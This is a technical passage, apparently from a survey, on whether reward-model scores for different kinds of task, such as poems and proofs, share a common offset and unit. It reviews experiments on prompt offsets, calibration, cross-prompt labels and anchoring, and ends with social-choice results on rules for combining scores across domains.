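On a second data set, HelpSteer2, the average scores look much less trustworthy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts, rather than among responses to the same prompt. The share was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six reward models and −0.01, zero within the error of the estimate, for human ratings of the same responses. The models scored responses to some prompts much higher than responses to others, even though the raters saw no consistent difference in quality between prompts.

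This doesn't contradict the losses from centering, because those come from HelpSteer, where differences between prompts account for a 0.26 share of the variation in human ratings. The models' averages partly tracked real differences in quality there. Their average score for two responses to each prompt correlated across prompts at 0.22 to 0.31 with the average human rating of the other two. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models came fairly close to what the ratings allow. But differences between prompts made up 0.45 or more of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer too, well above the human share. The models' averages seem to mix real differences in quality with differences that raters don't recognize. Centering removes both, which is harmful when the real differences are useful enough.

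Prompt length may be one source of unwanted score differences between prompts. The researchers split 356 single-question prompts from HelpSteer2 into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 reward models in this test scored responses to the longer prompts lower, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed between the two halves.

The share of variation alone can't show which model selects better responses, because stretching the top of a scale can change the share without changing which responses score highest.

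A fixed threshold is a harder test than keeping the top 30% of a pool, because scores must keep the same meaning from one pool to the next. The researchers set a threshold for each model that kept 30% of the responses on half of HelpSteer. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. HelpSteer2 has responses from other sources, so more of them may have been good enough to pass. But a developer who relied on one of these thresholds would have kept up to twice as much data as planned.

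It isn't clear how much these errors affect the final policy. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained policies on data selected with either raw or centered scores. Both policies won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the starting model. Since neither improved much on that model, the experiment couldn't show which selection method was better.

### Teaching a reward model the right level

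Ratings of individual responses can supply the levels that pairwise comparisons leave free. For the n responses to one prompt, let r_j be the reward that the model gives to response j, h_j the human rating, e_j = r_j − h_j the error, and ē the average error. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē²

The first part depends only on the differences between responses to the prompt. The second is the squared gap between the prompt's average reward and its average rating. If the ratings are 3, 2, 2 and 1 and the rewards are 5, 4, 4 and 3, every reward is 2 too high. The first part is zero, because the rewards differ from each other by the same amounts as the ratings, and the second part is 4.

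Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways. The first version used both parts with the correct average ratings, the second used both parts but shuffled the average ratings among the prompts, and the third used only the first part. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

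At the larger size, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those chosen by the version without averages and 0.111 points higher than those chosen by the shuffled version. At the smaller size, the gains were 0.095 and 0.122 points. The correct and shuffled versions both train on a target for the level, so the gain over the shuffled version must come from matching each prompt with its own average.

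The version without averages was slightly better at ordering two responses to the same prompt. At the larger size, it was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the version with correct averages. A developer who chose a model by the usual benchmarks would pick the version without averages and get worse data from a mixed pool.

### Learning from satisfied and dissatisfied users

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to make scores comparable across prompts by training on users' reactions. They took real conversations with chatbots and had a language model classify the user's reply to each response, from rejection to satisfaction. After discarding unclear cases, they had 186,000 responses labeled from 1 to 4.

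The reward model predicts the probabilities that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is the expected label, which equals one plus the sum of these probabilities. Each label applies to a single response, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores would make the predictions worse. The labels therefore determine the offset between poem scores and proof scores, provided a given label means the same for both.

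Peng and colleagues tested the model on 948 responses from conversations outside the training data. They measured how often a response with positive feedback scored above one with negative feedback, whatever the two users had asked for. Their model did clearly better than reward models trained on pairs. This is evidence that scores are comparable across ordinary requests, but the same procedure produced the training and test labels, which gave their model an advantage.

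The advantage disappears on human ratings. In the HelpSteer pool, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that WildReward chose responses rated 3.24 on average, within the range of the six other reward models. Centering lowered this average by 0.165 points, which was also within the other models' range.

User reactions may also mean different things in different domains. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82% of the users' next messages contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users are likely to point out a mistake they find in a proof, but may move on from a dull poem without comment. If so, dull poems would be missing from the negative labels, and the model would score them too high relative to faulty proofs.

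### When the wrong kind of text gets the higher score

Offsets can also distort training on a single prompt if the policy can answer it with more than one kind of text, such as a poem or a proof about infinity. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how. Suppose each comparison in the training data is between two academic papers, for a prompt that asks for a paper, or between two short briefs, for a prompt that asks for a brief. These comparisons don't determine the offset between the two groups. A reward model reads the prompt and the response together, so it may attach a high offset to anything that looks like an academic paper, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. If the policy then answers a request for a brief with a paper on the right subject, the paper may score higher than a good brief, and training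 would then teach the policy to write papers whatever the user wants.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a simple advertising phrase about healthy eating, and the candidate responses include an advertisement, a technology article and a poem. An ordinary reward model scored the article highest, at −3.01, just above the advertisement at −3.15. With the paper's correction, the advertisement scored highest, at −4.19, and the article scored −5.76.

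The correction gives the reward model an extra output that predicts the average score of a prompt's responses, and subtracts this prediction from every score. The prediction depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it can't change the order of two responses to the same prompt. The new order must come from retraining the reward model, and the training now also pulls each score towards the predicted average. A single example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

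### Scores squeezed into a narrow range

A score's unit can be wrong as well as its offset. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges of video often score within a narrow range, and they warn that the scale may also shift with the wording of the prompt. They had a 7-billion-parameter model score 240 videos from 1 to 5. Its scores averaged 4.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.20, while human scores averaged about 3.65. In a test on 240 pairs of videos, the model gave the two videos different scores in only 58 pairs.

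The researchers then averaged the marks from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, instead of using the mark the model wrote down. This separated nearly all the pairs. Adding a rubric increased the standard deviation of the scores from 0.26 to 0.47 but reduced the share of pairs in the right order from 79.5% to 75.4%, so spreading scores out doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

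A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the opposite problem and spread its marks too widely. On a larger set of about 1,000 videos, its marks had a standard deviation of 1.50. With a rubric, the standard deviation fell to 1.16 and the correlation with human marks rose from 0.49 to 0.59. The two sets of videos differ, but the contrast suggests that judges can use the same five-point scale very differently. If one judge gave poems a narrow range of marks but used the whole scale for essays, one point would represent a larger improvement in a poem than in an essay.

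### Does calibration carry over between domains?

A probability has a fixed offset and unit. If a judge's scores are *calibrated*, about 80% of the responses it scores 0.8 are correct, whether they are solutions to equations or computer programs. Ordinary reward scores don't have this property. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used the logistic function to turn a leading reward model's scores into probabilities, and found that only 47% of responses were correct where the predicted probability was 0.90.

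They then tested whether calibration on mathematics also works elsewhere. Their judge, built by their company FuturixAI, reads a response and gives a probability p that it is correct. They adjusted p to

σ(a ln(p/(1 − p)) + b)

and chose a and b to fit 1,024 mathematical answers that they knew to be right or wrong. The result, a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, turns a probability of 0.90 into about 0.85. They applied the same two numbers to four other domains, and did the same for a second judge, an ordinary language model of similar size with its own fitted values. The table gives the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, before and after the adjustment.

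| Domain | Company's judge, before | Company's judge, after | Ordinary judge, before | Ordinary judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for the fit) | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

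The adjustment helped the company's judge in every domain, but its scores for code remained poorly calibrated. Before the adjustment, only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87% of the mathematical answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads a program without running it can miss the rare case in which the program fails. Fitting a and b to 100 labelled programs instead reduced the gap for code to 0.090. The original adjustment made the ordinary judge worse in all four new domains, so whether it transfers depends on the judge.

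Calibration can fail within a domain too. When the researchers trained a policy only on math problems that it mostly failed, the adjusted probabilities averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A policy trained on a mix of domains may face hard problems in one and easy problems in another, which would make a judge's scores too high in the harder domain.

### What the labels compare

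A calibrated judge of proofs estimates the probability that a proof is correct. A poem has no correct answer, so a developer would have to choose another event to predict, such as a reader wanting to keep the poem. A score of 0.8 would then mean an 80% chance of success on either task, but the probabilities wouldn't determine how much a correct proof is worth relative to a poem that a reader wants to keep.

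Helpfulness ratings have a similar limit. The HelpSteer raters scored how well each response served its own prompt, so a limerick and a proof that both get a 4 are equal only in that each is an excellent answer to its prompt. A reward model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would compare how well a poem and a proof each served their prompts.

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, came closer to comparing different tasks. They collected about 2,100 conversations on more than 20 kinds of task, from brainstorming to troubleshooting, and asked participants to rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale. They formed 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings, not necessarily on the same topic. A language model that read the transcripts identified the more satisfying conversation 70% of the time. A model that used only features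 such as timing, repetition and changes of subject was right 68% of the time, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. Satisfaction is therefore partly predictable across tasks. But participants rated each conversation separately, and nobody compared the two in a pair directly.

Most of this evidence also concerns levels of quality rather than improvements in it. A reward model could rank a whole pool correctly and still raise its score more for a small improvement in a poem than for a large improvement in a proof. None of these researchers asked people whether a particular poem is better than a particular proof, or which of two improvements, one in each domain, is worth more.

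## Can the missing comparisons be collected?

A developer who wants poem scores and proof scores on one scale can ask judges to compare poems with proofs, or can measure both against something else, such as a fixed standard or a price. Estimating the offset between the two scales would take few judgements. Suppose the developer already has scores within each domain, and 100 judges compare one poem with one proof and split evenly. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two texts the same score, with a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2 points.

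Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, work out which comparisons are worth collecting. In a linear reward model, the information a comparison gives about a feature's weight is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that feature between the two texts, where p is the probability that a judge prefers the first text. The offset between poems and proofs is the weight of the feature "is a proof". Only pairs of a poem and a proof differ in that feature, and they are most informative when the two texts are evenly matched. If 99% of judges would prefer the proof, the developer needs about 25 times as many judgements as with evenly matched pairs to get the same precision.

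The cost of labels is therefore a minor obstacle. It is harder to decide what to ask the judges and whether their answers mean anything.

### Which response did its own job better?

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected judgements across prompts, using summaries of Reddit posts and answers from a set of helpful dialogues. They paired each response at random with a response to a different prompt from the same data set. Annotators chose the response that better answered its own instruction, or called the two equal. In one pair, one user asks why a dog keeps scratching, and the assistant suggests dry skin as the cause and a bath as the remedy. The other user asks for a chili recipe, and the assistant replies that it has no experience in cooking. Each response had lost to another answer to its own prompt, but the annotator preferred the one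 about the dog because it at least answered the question.

Agreement was only a little lower when people compared responses to different prompts. Two annotators agreed on 62% of summary pairs when the posts differed and 69% when the post was the same. For dialogues, the figures were 68.8% and 70.1%. The cross-prompt judgements also added information, because winning one same-prompt comparison is evidently a weak guide to a response's quality. When annotators compared a response that had won its same-prompt comparison with one that had lost, they preferred the loser 19% of the time and called the two equal 28% of the time.

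To train on these judgements, Bansal and colleagues devised *joint preference optimization*, or JPO. DPO uses the probability of a response given its prompt, and JPO uses the probability of the prompt and response together. The implied reward is

β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln(π(x) / π_ref(x))

where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text of the prompt itself. The first term is the same as in DPO. The second is equal for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels in same-prompt pairs, but in other pairs it can absorb the offset. A model can fit a preference for a poem over a proof partly by treating the poem's prompt as a likelier piece of text, which by itself changes nothing about how it answers either prompt.

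JPO still improved the answers. With labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its win rate against reference answers was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogues. JPO had about twice as many comparisons in that test, but on summaries it still led by 4.2 points when the totals were equal. These win rates compare answers to the same prompt, so they can't show whether the model learned a correct offset. Each pair also came from a single data set, so nobody compared a summary with a recipe, let alone a poem with a proof. Bansal and colleagues doubt that answers to very dissimilar instructions can be compared fairly, such as a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbor's wifi. They suggest pairing only similar instructions, which would rule out pairing poems with proofs.

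If a developer did collect such pairs, one poem and one proof judged equally good would fix the offset between the two domains, provided that they already shared a unit. Two such matches at different levels of quality would fix the unit as well. Suppose judges rate a poem marked 5 out of 10 as equal to a proof marked 2 out of 7, and a poem marked 8 as equal to a proof marked 6. Three marks on the poem scale then equal four on the proof scale, so a poem marked 6.5 should match a proof marked 4. A third comparison can test this prediction.

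The resulting scale depends on the question asked. If the question is how well each text answers its own prompt, a perfect limerick scores the same as a perfect proof, and the step from poor to perfect is equally large for both, as in the HelpSteer ratings. A developer who thinks a perfect proof is worth more has to ask a different question.

### Are labels across prompts more accurate?

Sun and colleagues prove that annotators label pairs of responses to different prompts more accurately, on average, than pairs from the same prompt. Responses to the same prompt differ in quality only because the model's answers vary. Across prompts, quality also varies because some prompts get better answers than others. The average difference is therefore larger, and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

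In the Gaussian (normal) example from the same section, annotators of a given skill label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. For pairs from different prompts, the rate rises to 72.5% if the prompts' average quality varies as much as the quality of responses to one prompt, because the variance of the difference doubles. If the variance of the averages is three times the variance among responses to one prompt, the rate is 77.8%. The theorem covers any symmetric distribution with a single peak, as long as accuracy rises with the difference in quality at a diminishing rate.

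In this theorem, a label is "correct" if it agrees with the true utility, and the first assumption is that every response to every prompt has a true utility. The dispute is over whether such a utility exists for poems and proofs together. The theorem also holds for any offset between the two. If we add 10 to the true utility of every proof, annotators in the Gaussian example will label more than 99.9% of poem–proof pairs correctly, because they will nearly always choose the proof. If we add 10 to every poem instead, they will be just as accurate, but will nearly always choose the poem.

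The experiments make the same assumption. An existing reward model, with simulated mistakes, labeled the pairs in place of human annotators, so the labels came from a common scale. Sun and colleagues trained new reward models on 40,000 labeled pairs, used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and scored the picks with the original reward model. Training on pairs from different prompts gave better picks across six language models and two data sets.

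Pairing across prompts helped more when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairing across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, pairing across prompts made little difference. Randomly drawn pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so the benefit may be common in practice. But the benefit is in ranking responses to the same prompt, and the experiments don't test whether the learned offsets were right.

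### Two fixed thresholds

Judges can also compare each text with a fixed standard instead of with another text. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two such standards can determine. In its model, readers' opinions of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, so a divisive response has a large s. As in the earlier model of judges with random errors, preferences alone do not determine the offset or the unit.

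Now set two thresholds, τ₁ for "acceptable" and a higher one, τ₂, for "excellent". Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of readers who place a response above each. If z₁ and z₂ are the points below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Let the thresholds be 0 for acceptable and 1 for excellent. The first fixes the scale's offset, and the second fixes its unit. If 69% of readers call a poem acceptable and 31% call it excellent, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so s = 1 and r = 0.5. If 97.7% call a proof acceptable and 2.3% call it excellent, z₁ is 2 and z₂ is −2, so s = 0.25 and r is again 0.5. The two texts have the same average quality, but readers disagree four times as much about the poem.

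All of this requires "acceptable" and "excellent" to mark the same two points for poems and proofs. But what counts as acceptable depends on the kind of thing being judged, as with Geach's "good". A mathematician may reject a proof for one false step, while an editor may accept a poem with a weak line. A developer can replace "acceptable" with a decision that applies to both, such as whether to show the response to the user or try again. The threshold then has the same meaning for both, but it marks what is good enough to send, and a user with no alternative may accept a poor proof more readily than a poor poem.

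Fang and colleagues didn't ask people for these labels. They took scores from an existing reward model or an AI judge and placed the thresholds at two quantiles of those scores. The thresholds therefore inherit whatever scale the scorer uses across tasks. In the batch from the first section, the top quarter of the pool contains only poems. Separate quantiles for each domain would avoid that result, but they would make the top quarter of poems and the top quarter of proofs equally excellent by decree. (The average ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used as training targets also act as anchors, and they also depend on raters using one standard.)

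With thresholds from an AI judge, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench test from 71.7% to 80.4% with one training data set and from 79.4% to 83.8% with another. Like RewardBench 2, the test compares only responses to the same prompt, so it can't measure the scorer's offset between domains.

### Models that take both tests

Educational testing offers another link. If the same students sit two exams, their results show how the exams compare in difficulty. In *item response theory*, a person with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

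σ(a(θ − b))

where a is the task's sharpness, meaning how quickly success becomes likelier as ability increases. Each exam on its own leaves the zero and the unit of ability free. Language models can play the students. Suppose a separate fit to proofs gives three models abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a fit to poems gives the same models 1, 1.5 and 2. Poem ability is then 1.5 plus half of proof ability. The 1.5 fixes the offset and the half fixes the unit, so a poem task of difficulty 2 matches a proof task of difficulty 1.

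This works only if a single ability drives success at both poems and proofs. If the model that is best at proofs is worst at poems, no straight line with a positive slope can map one scale onto the other.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, applied item response theory to 18 language models, which all answered every question in four domains: coding, mathematics, specialist knowledge and everyday requests. The first three domains combined benchmark questions, which have right answers, with open-ended requests, which a reward model scored. Li and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately in each domain, so their results link checkable tasks to open-ended ones within a domain but don't link one domain to another.

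Even there, a single ability is a rough fit. In mathematics, the models' ranking on benchmark answers had a correlation of only 0.57 with their ranking on open-ended answers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For coding the correlation was 0.77. Poems and proofs have less in common than two kinds of mathematics question, so rankings on them would probably be less correlated.

The everyday requests had no benchmark questions to anchor them. When Li and colleagues replaced their own reward model with a public one that agrees less well with people, the new ranking of the 18 models on these requests correlated at 0.25 with the old one. In the three domains with benchmark questions, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.99. The benchmark questions seem to account for much of that stability, because the combined rankings under the public reward model almost exactly matched the benchmark-only rankings.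 If a developer joined poems to proofs in this way, the proofs could determine the models' abilities, and the poems would have to be fitted to those abilities. Li and colleagues suggest giving each model several abilities in future versions. That would describe the models better, but separate abilities for poetry and mathematics would remove the link between the two scales.

Linking also measures difficulty rather than worth. Writing a sonnet without the letter "e" may be as hard for current models as proving a useful lemma, and linking would then give the two equal credit. The method also requires a definition of success on a poem, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

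### Percentiles, money and time

A percentile score is the share of a reference group's attempts that a response beats. It fixes the offset and the unit but, like Bale's rule, only relative to the chosen group. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself justify adding scores from different judges, and recommends calibrating them against a common target. The same problem arises across domains, since a gap of ten percentile points may be the difference between two nearly identical poems or between a sound proof and a flawed one.

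The quality of a poem and the quality of a proof can each be compared with an amount of money. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that choices between responses to the same prompt can't always identify the best model. Suppose model A writes better poems and model B writes better proofs. Two developers prefer the same poem and the same proof, but one cares more about poems and the other about proofs. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm gives them both the same model, which is wrong for one of them. The paper also proves that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset that may differ from prompt to prompt.

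To find the unit that all prompts must share, researchers asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures was valued at 6.34 on the rescaled measure, and replacing an adequate explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly better one at 0.13. A reward model can learn from these values by matching the gaps between its scores to them. Because people valued improvements and not whole responses, the data determine the unit but not the offset. Training on a fixed mix of prompts requires only the unit.

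Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the prices predict what people want overall. They built pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so that a person could judge the models as wholes. In 90% of cases, training on the prices favored the model that the person preferred, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the prices matched the person's choice 92% of the time and DPO 33%. This is the most direct evidence so far that people can weigh gains on one prompt against gains on another, though the prompts came from general chat, not from domains as far apart as poetry and mathematics.

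Prices also introduce distortions. Nobody had to pay, and the theory assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have spent. The researchers also divided each person's prices by that person's standard deviation, so someone who cares little about any of the improvements has as much influence as someone who cares a lot. A developer could avoid using money by asking people which of two improvements matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences in utility determines the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit.

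Working time saved is another candidate for a common measure. It has a natural zero, since a useless response saves no time, and an hour is the same length for a poet and a mathematician. But it measures only the labor a response replaces, regardless of how much anyone wanted the result.

These measures can contradict each other. The table uses invented figures for two improvements, one to a wedding poem and one to a proof a student needs for a course.

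| Yardstick | Better poem | Better proof | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a reference model's attempts beaten | 50% to 60% | 50% to 90% | proof |
| Share of experts' attempts beaten | 10% to 20% | 1% to 5% | poem |
| What the user would pay | $100 | $10 | poem |
| Working time saved | 1 hour | 3 hours | proof |

The two percentile rows differ because nearly all experts write a clean proof of a course exercise, so even a much better proof overtakes few of them. Money and time give different results because the couple will pay a lot for one good poem and the student has little to spend. The improved poem is worth ten improved proofs by price, but only a third of an improved proof by time. These rates differ by a factor of 30, and measuring the poem or the proof further would not show which one to use.

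### What if people answer anyway?

Judges who must pick a winner will pick one even if neither text is better, and the Bradley-Terry model will turn their picks into scores. Letting them answer "equal", as Bansal and colleagues did, only partly solves this. Among pairs in which both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost them, annotators called 29% equal. Those pairs could include texts that are exactly equal, texts that are on a par and texts that the annotator found too tedious to compare.

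The easiest check is to ask a judge the same question again. If the answer changes from one week to the next, or when the two texts swap places, it probably doesn't reflect a settled view. Comparisons between answers to a single prompt provide a baseline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave the two orders of each pair to different qualified people and found high rates of inconsistency, even though both responses answered the same question. Part of that inconsistency is disagreement between people, so a test for poems and proofs should put both orders to the same person. Passing would not be enough, because a judge who always prefers proofs would also pass.

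Cycles that include both poems and proofs are harder to produce by habit. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a subtler failure, in which a judge ties text A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Such failures are common among AI judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that 85–90% of transitivity violations come from ties.

That pattern is the small-improvement argument expressed as data about the original poem, the proof and an improved version of the poem. When judges must pick one text of each pair, the test uses percentages. If they split evenly between the original poem and the proof, and 80% prefer the improved poem to the original, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 80% will prefer the improved poem to the proof. A result of 55% would mean the model doesn't fit.

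An even split wouldn't yet mean that the texts have no ranking. Judges may find it harder to compare a poem with a proof than with another poem, and the extra noise in their choices would also pull the results towards an even split. Repeating the comparisons with the same judge can separate the two explanations. If every time the judge notices the mended line and still calls both versions of the poem equal to the proof, noise is an unlikely cause.

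Nobody appears to have run this test on poems and proofs. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, which can be high even if everyone follows the same arbitrary habit. Sun and colleagues used simulated annotators whose choices each came from a single score plus noise, so those choices could not have revealed a missing ranking.

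## Which rules may combine scores from different domains?

Suppose a developer has measured how well several candidate policies write poems and proofs. To choose one of them, or to train a new one, the developer still needs a rule that combines the two results. Multi-domain training usually adds them, in the weighted sum that Yu and colleagues describe. A developer can also multiply a domain's rewards by a separate weight. Let α be a domain's share of the prompts, w its separate weight, u the points that its scorer awards per step of quality, and q the average quality in those steps. Training then maximizes

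Σ α w u q

where the sum runs over the domains. The best policy depends only on the product αwu for each domain. Say three quarters of the prompts ask for proofs, poems have a weight of 2 and proofs a weight of 1, and the developer divides the poem marks by ten. The product is 0.75 × 1 × 1 = 0.75 for the rate of valid proofs and 0.25 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a poem mark, so a rise of 0.1 in the proof rate makes up for a loss of 1.5 marks. A developer who thinks that the weight of 2 makes poems count double has overlooked the other two factors.

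### Policies that no weighted sum selects

Changing the weights can't make every reasonable policy come out best. Suppose a developer can train only these three:

| Policy | Average poem mark | Rate of valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 5 | 0.9 |
| Z | 6.5 | 0.55 |

X, Y and Z are all on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies that the developer cannot improve in one domain without a loss in the other. Let a poem mark be worth w and a proof rate of 1 be worth 1. Z beats Y only if 6.5w + 0.55 > 5w + 0.9, which requires w > 0.233. Z beats X only if 6.5w + 0.55 > 9w + 0.2, which requires w < 0.14. No weight meets both conditions, so Z is never the best policy. As w rises past 0.175, the best policy changes from Y to X.

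On a graph of the two averages, the straight line from X to Y passes through a proof rate of 0.64 at 6.5 poem marks. Z lies below this line, where the frontier curves inward. For given weights, policies with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, so the highest such line that reaches any policy always passes through X or Y. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues use this geometry in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) to argue that a single reward can prevent an agent from finding the trade-off its designers want.

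The dent would disappear if one policy could choose at random, for each prompt, whether to answer as X or as Y. Its averages could then fall anywhere on the line between X and Y, including points better than Z in both domains. (A developer who could keep both models would do better still by sending poems to X and proofs to Y.) The problem therefore arises only when a single network is too limited to reproduce both behaviors. In that case, other rules can select Z, such as maximizing the proof rate among policies whose poems average at least 6.

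### Two models and three rules

Model A averages 6 on poems and has a proof rate of 0.6, while Model B averages 7 and has a proof rate of 0.5. The table compares them by the sum, the product, and the lower of the two results. Each cell gives A's combined score, then B's, then the winner.

| Poem marks | Sum | Product | Lower result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 6.6, 7.5: B | 3.6, 3.5: A | 0.6, 0.5: A |
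| Divided by 10 | 1.2, 1.2: tie | 0.36, 0.35: A | 0.6, 0.5: A |
| Divided by 20 | 0.9, 0.85: A | 0.18, 0.175: A | 0.3, 0.35: B |
| Minus 1 | 5.6, 6.5: B | 3.0, 3.0: tie | 0.6, 0.5: A |
| Minus 2 | 4.6, 5.5: B | 2.4, 2.5: B | 0.6, 0.5: A |

As in training, the sum needs a common unit but not a meaningful zero. The product doesn't need a common unit, because dividing all the poem marks by ten divides both products by ten, and A still wins. However, its result depends on which poem counts as worth zero. A proof rate is naturally zero when no proofs are valid. For a poem, zero might mean a blank page, a limerick that doesn't rhyme, or whatever the judge's instructions say.

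The product also sets an exchange rate, since a 1% gain in one domain makes up for a 1% loss in the other. Multiplying the two averages is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and the gradient of that sum is the poem gradient divided by the current poem average plus the proof gradient divided by the current proof rate. A developer who thinks a 1% change in poem quality matters more than a 1% change in the proof rate can raise the poem average to a power, and B scores higher if that power is above 1.18.

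The lower of the two results treats a poem average of 0.6 and a proof rate of 0.6 as equally good, which is a comparison of levels. (A later section covers training on the worst domain, which uses this rule.)

### Which rules survive a change of scale?

Economists have studied this problem for the welfare of people. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reviews a line of work that Amartya Sen began in 1970. It concerns rules that take everyone's welfare in each possible state of society and rank the states. The mathematics is the same if domains replace people and policies replace states. The standard conditions then become:

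- The rule gives a consistent ranking of the policies, whatever their scores.
- Its ranking of two policies depends only on the scores of those two.
- If one policy scores higher in every domain, it ranks higher overall.
- No single domain always decides the ranking.

Sen's method describes what scores mean by listing the changes of scale that must not affect the ranking. For instance, if poem marks have an arbitrary unit, multiplying them all by ten must not change the ranking. The table shows which rules remain when there are at least three policies. The last row applies when scores are positive and tiny changes in them never cause a jump in the ranking.

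| What the scores tell us | Changes that must not matter | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Order within each domain | any order-preserving change, chosen separately for each domain | none |
| Distances within each domain | a separate offset and unit for each domain | none |
| Gains across domains | a separate offset for each domain, but one change of unit for all | weighted sums |
| Levels across domains | one order-preserving change for all domains | the score at a fixed position, such as the lowest, if the rule treats domains alike |
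| Levels and gains across domains | one offset and one change of unit for all | sums, the lowest score, and some combinations, such as the average minus a fixed fraction of the gap |
| Ratios within each domain | a separate unit for each domain, with a fixed zero | weighted products |

Sen proved that knowing distances within each domain doesn't help on its own. To compare A with B, the rule may use only their own scores, which give one difference per domain. For example, B might lead by 1 mark on poems and A by 0.1 on proofs. But if each domain's unit is arbitrary, the poem difference could equally be 0.001 or 1,000. Only its direction is meaningful, so the rule can use only the two rankings. When a reward model is trained on separate comparisons of poems and proofs, its scores carry information about distances within each domain, but a rule of this kind can't use it.

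With a common unit, the only rules left are weighted sums, as Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the weights must be equal. That condition is attractive for people, since there is usually no reason to count one person's welfare more than another's, but not for domains. A developer may have good reasons to count medical questions more than limericks, and if proofs are split into algebra and geometry, equal weights would count proofs twice.

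If a developer can compare levels across domains but not gains, this leads to rules such as judging each policy by its weakest domain. If the developer can compare both, some compromises between the sum and the weakest domain become possible, but Roberts points out a limit. If the scores (10, 10) tie with (8, 14), they must also tie with (9, 12) and (6, 18), because changing the unit and zero shared by both domains turns one tie into another. A developer who accepts two points of gain for one point of loss near balance must therefore accept the same rate when one domain is far behind. A rule that required more gain per point lost as the gap widened would need scores with more than a common unit and a shared but arbitrary zero.

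Weymark and Tsui (1997) prove in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* that weighted products remain when only ratios within each domain have meaning. If scores can also be negative, the only continuous rules that still favour improvement in every domain at once rank by one domain alone. Reward models often give negative scores, and so do rubrics that deduct points for mistakes. Shifting those scores up to make them all positive would allow the product to be computed, but the size of the shift would affect the result, as it does for A and B.

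These theorems depend on the claim that a change of scale means nothing. The philosopher Nebel distinguishes a real change in well-being from a change in the unit that describes it. Similarly, poem marks might double because the judge has switched from a ten-point scale to a twenty-point scale, or because the poems have become twice as good. If a rule uses only the numbers and must ignore the first kind of doubling, it must also ignore the second. Developers usually know more than the numbers alone. For example, a proof rate of 0.6 is a fraction of actual attempts, so rescaling it would change what it describes.

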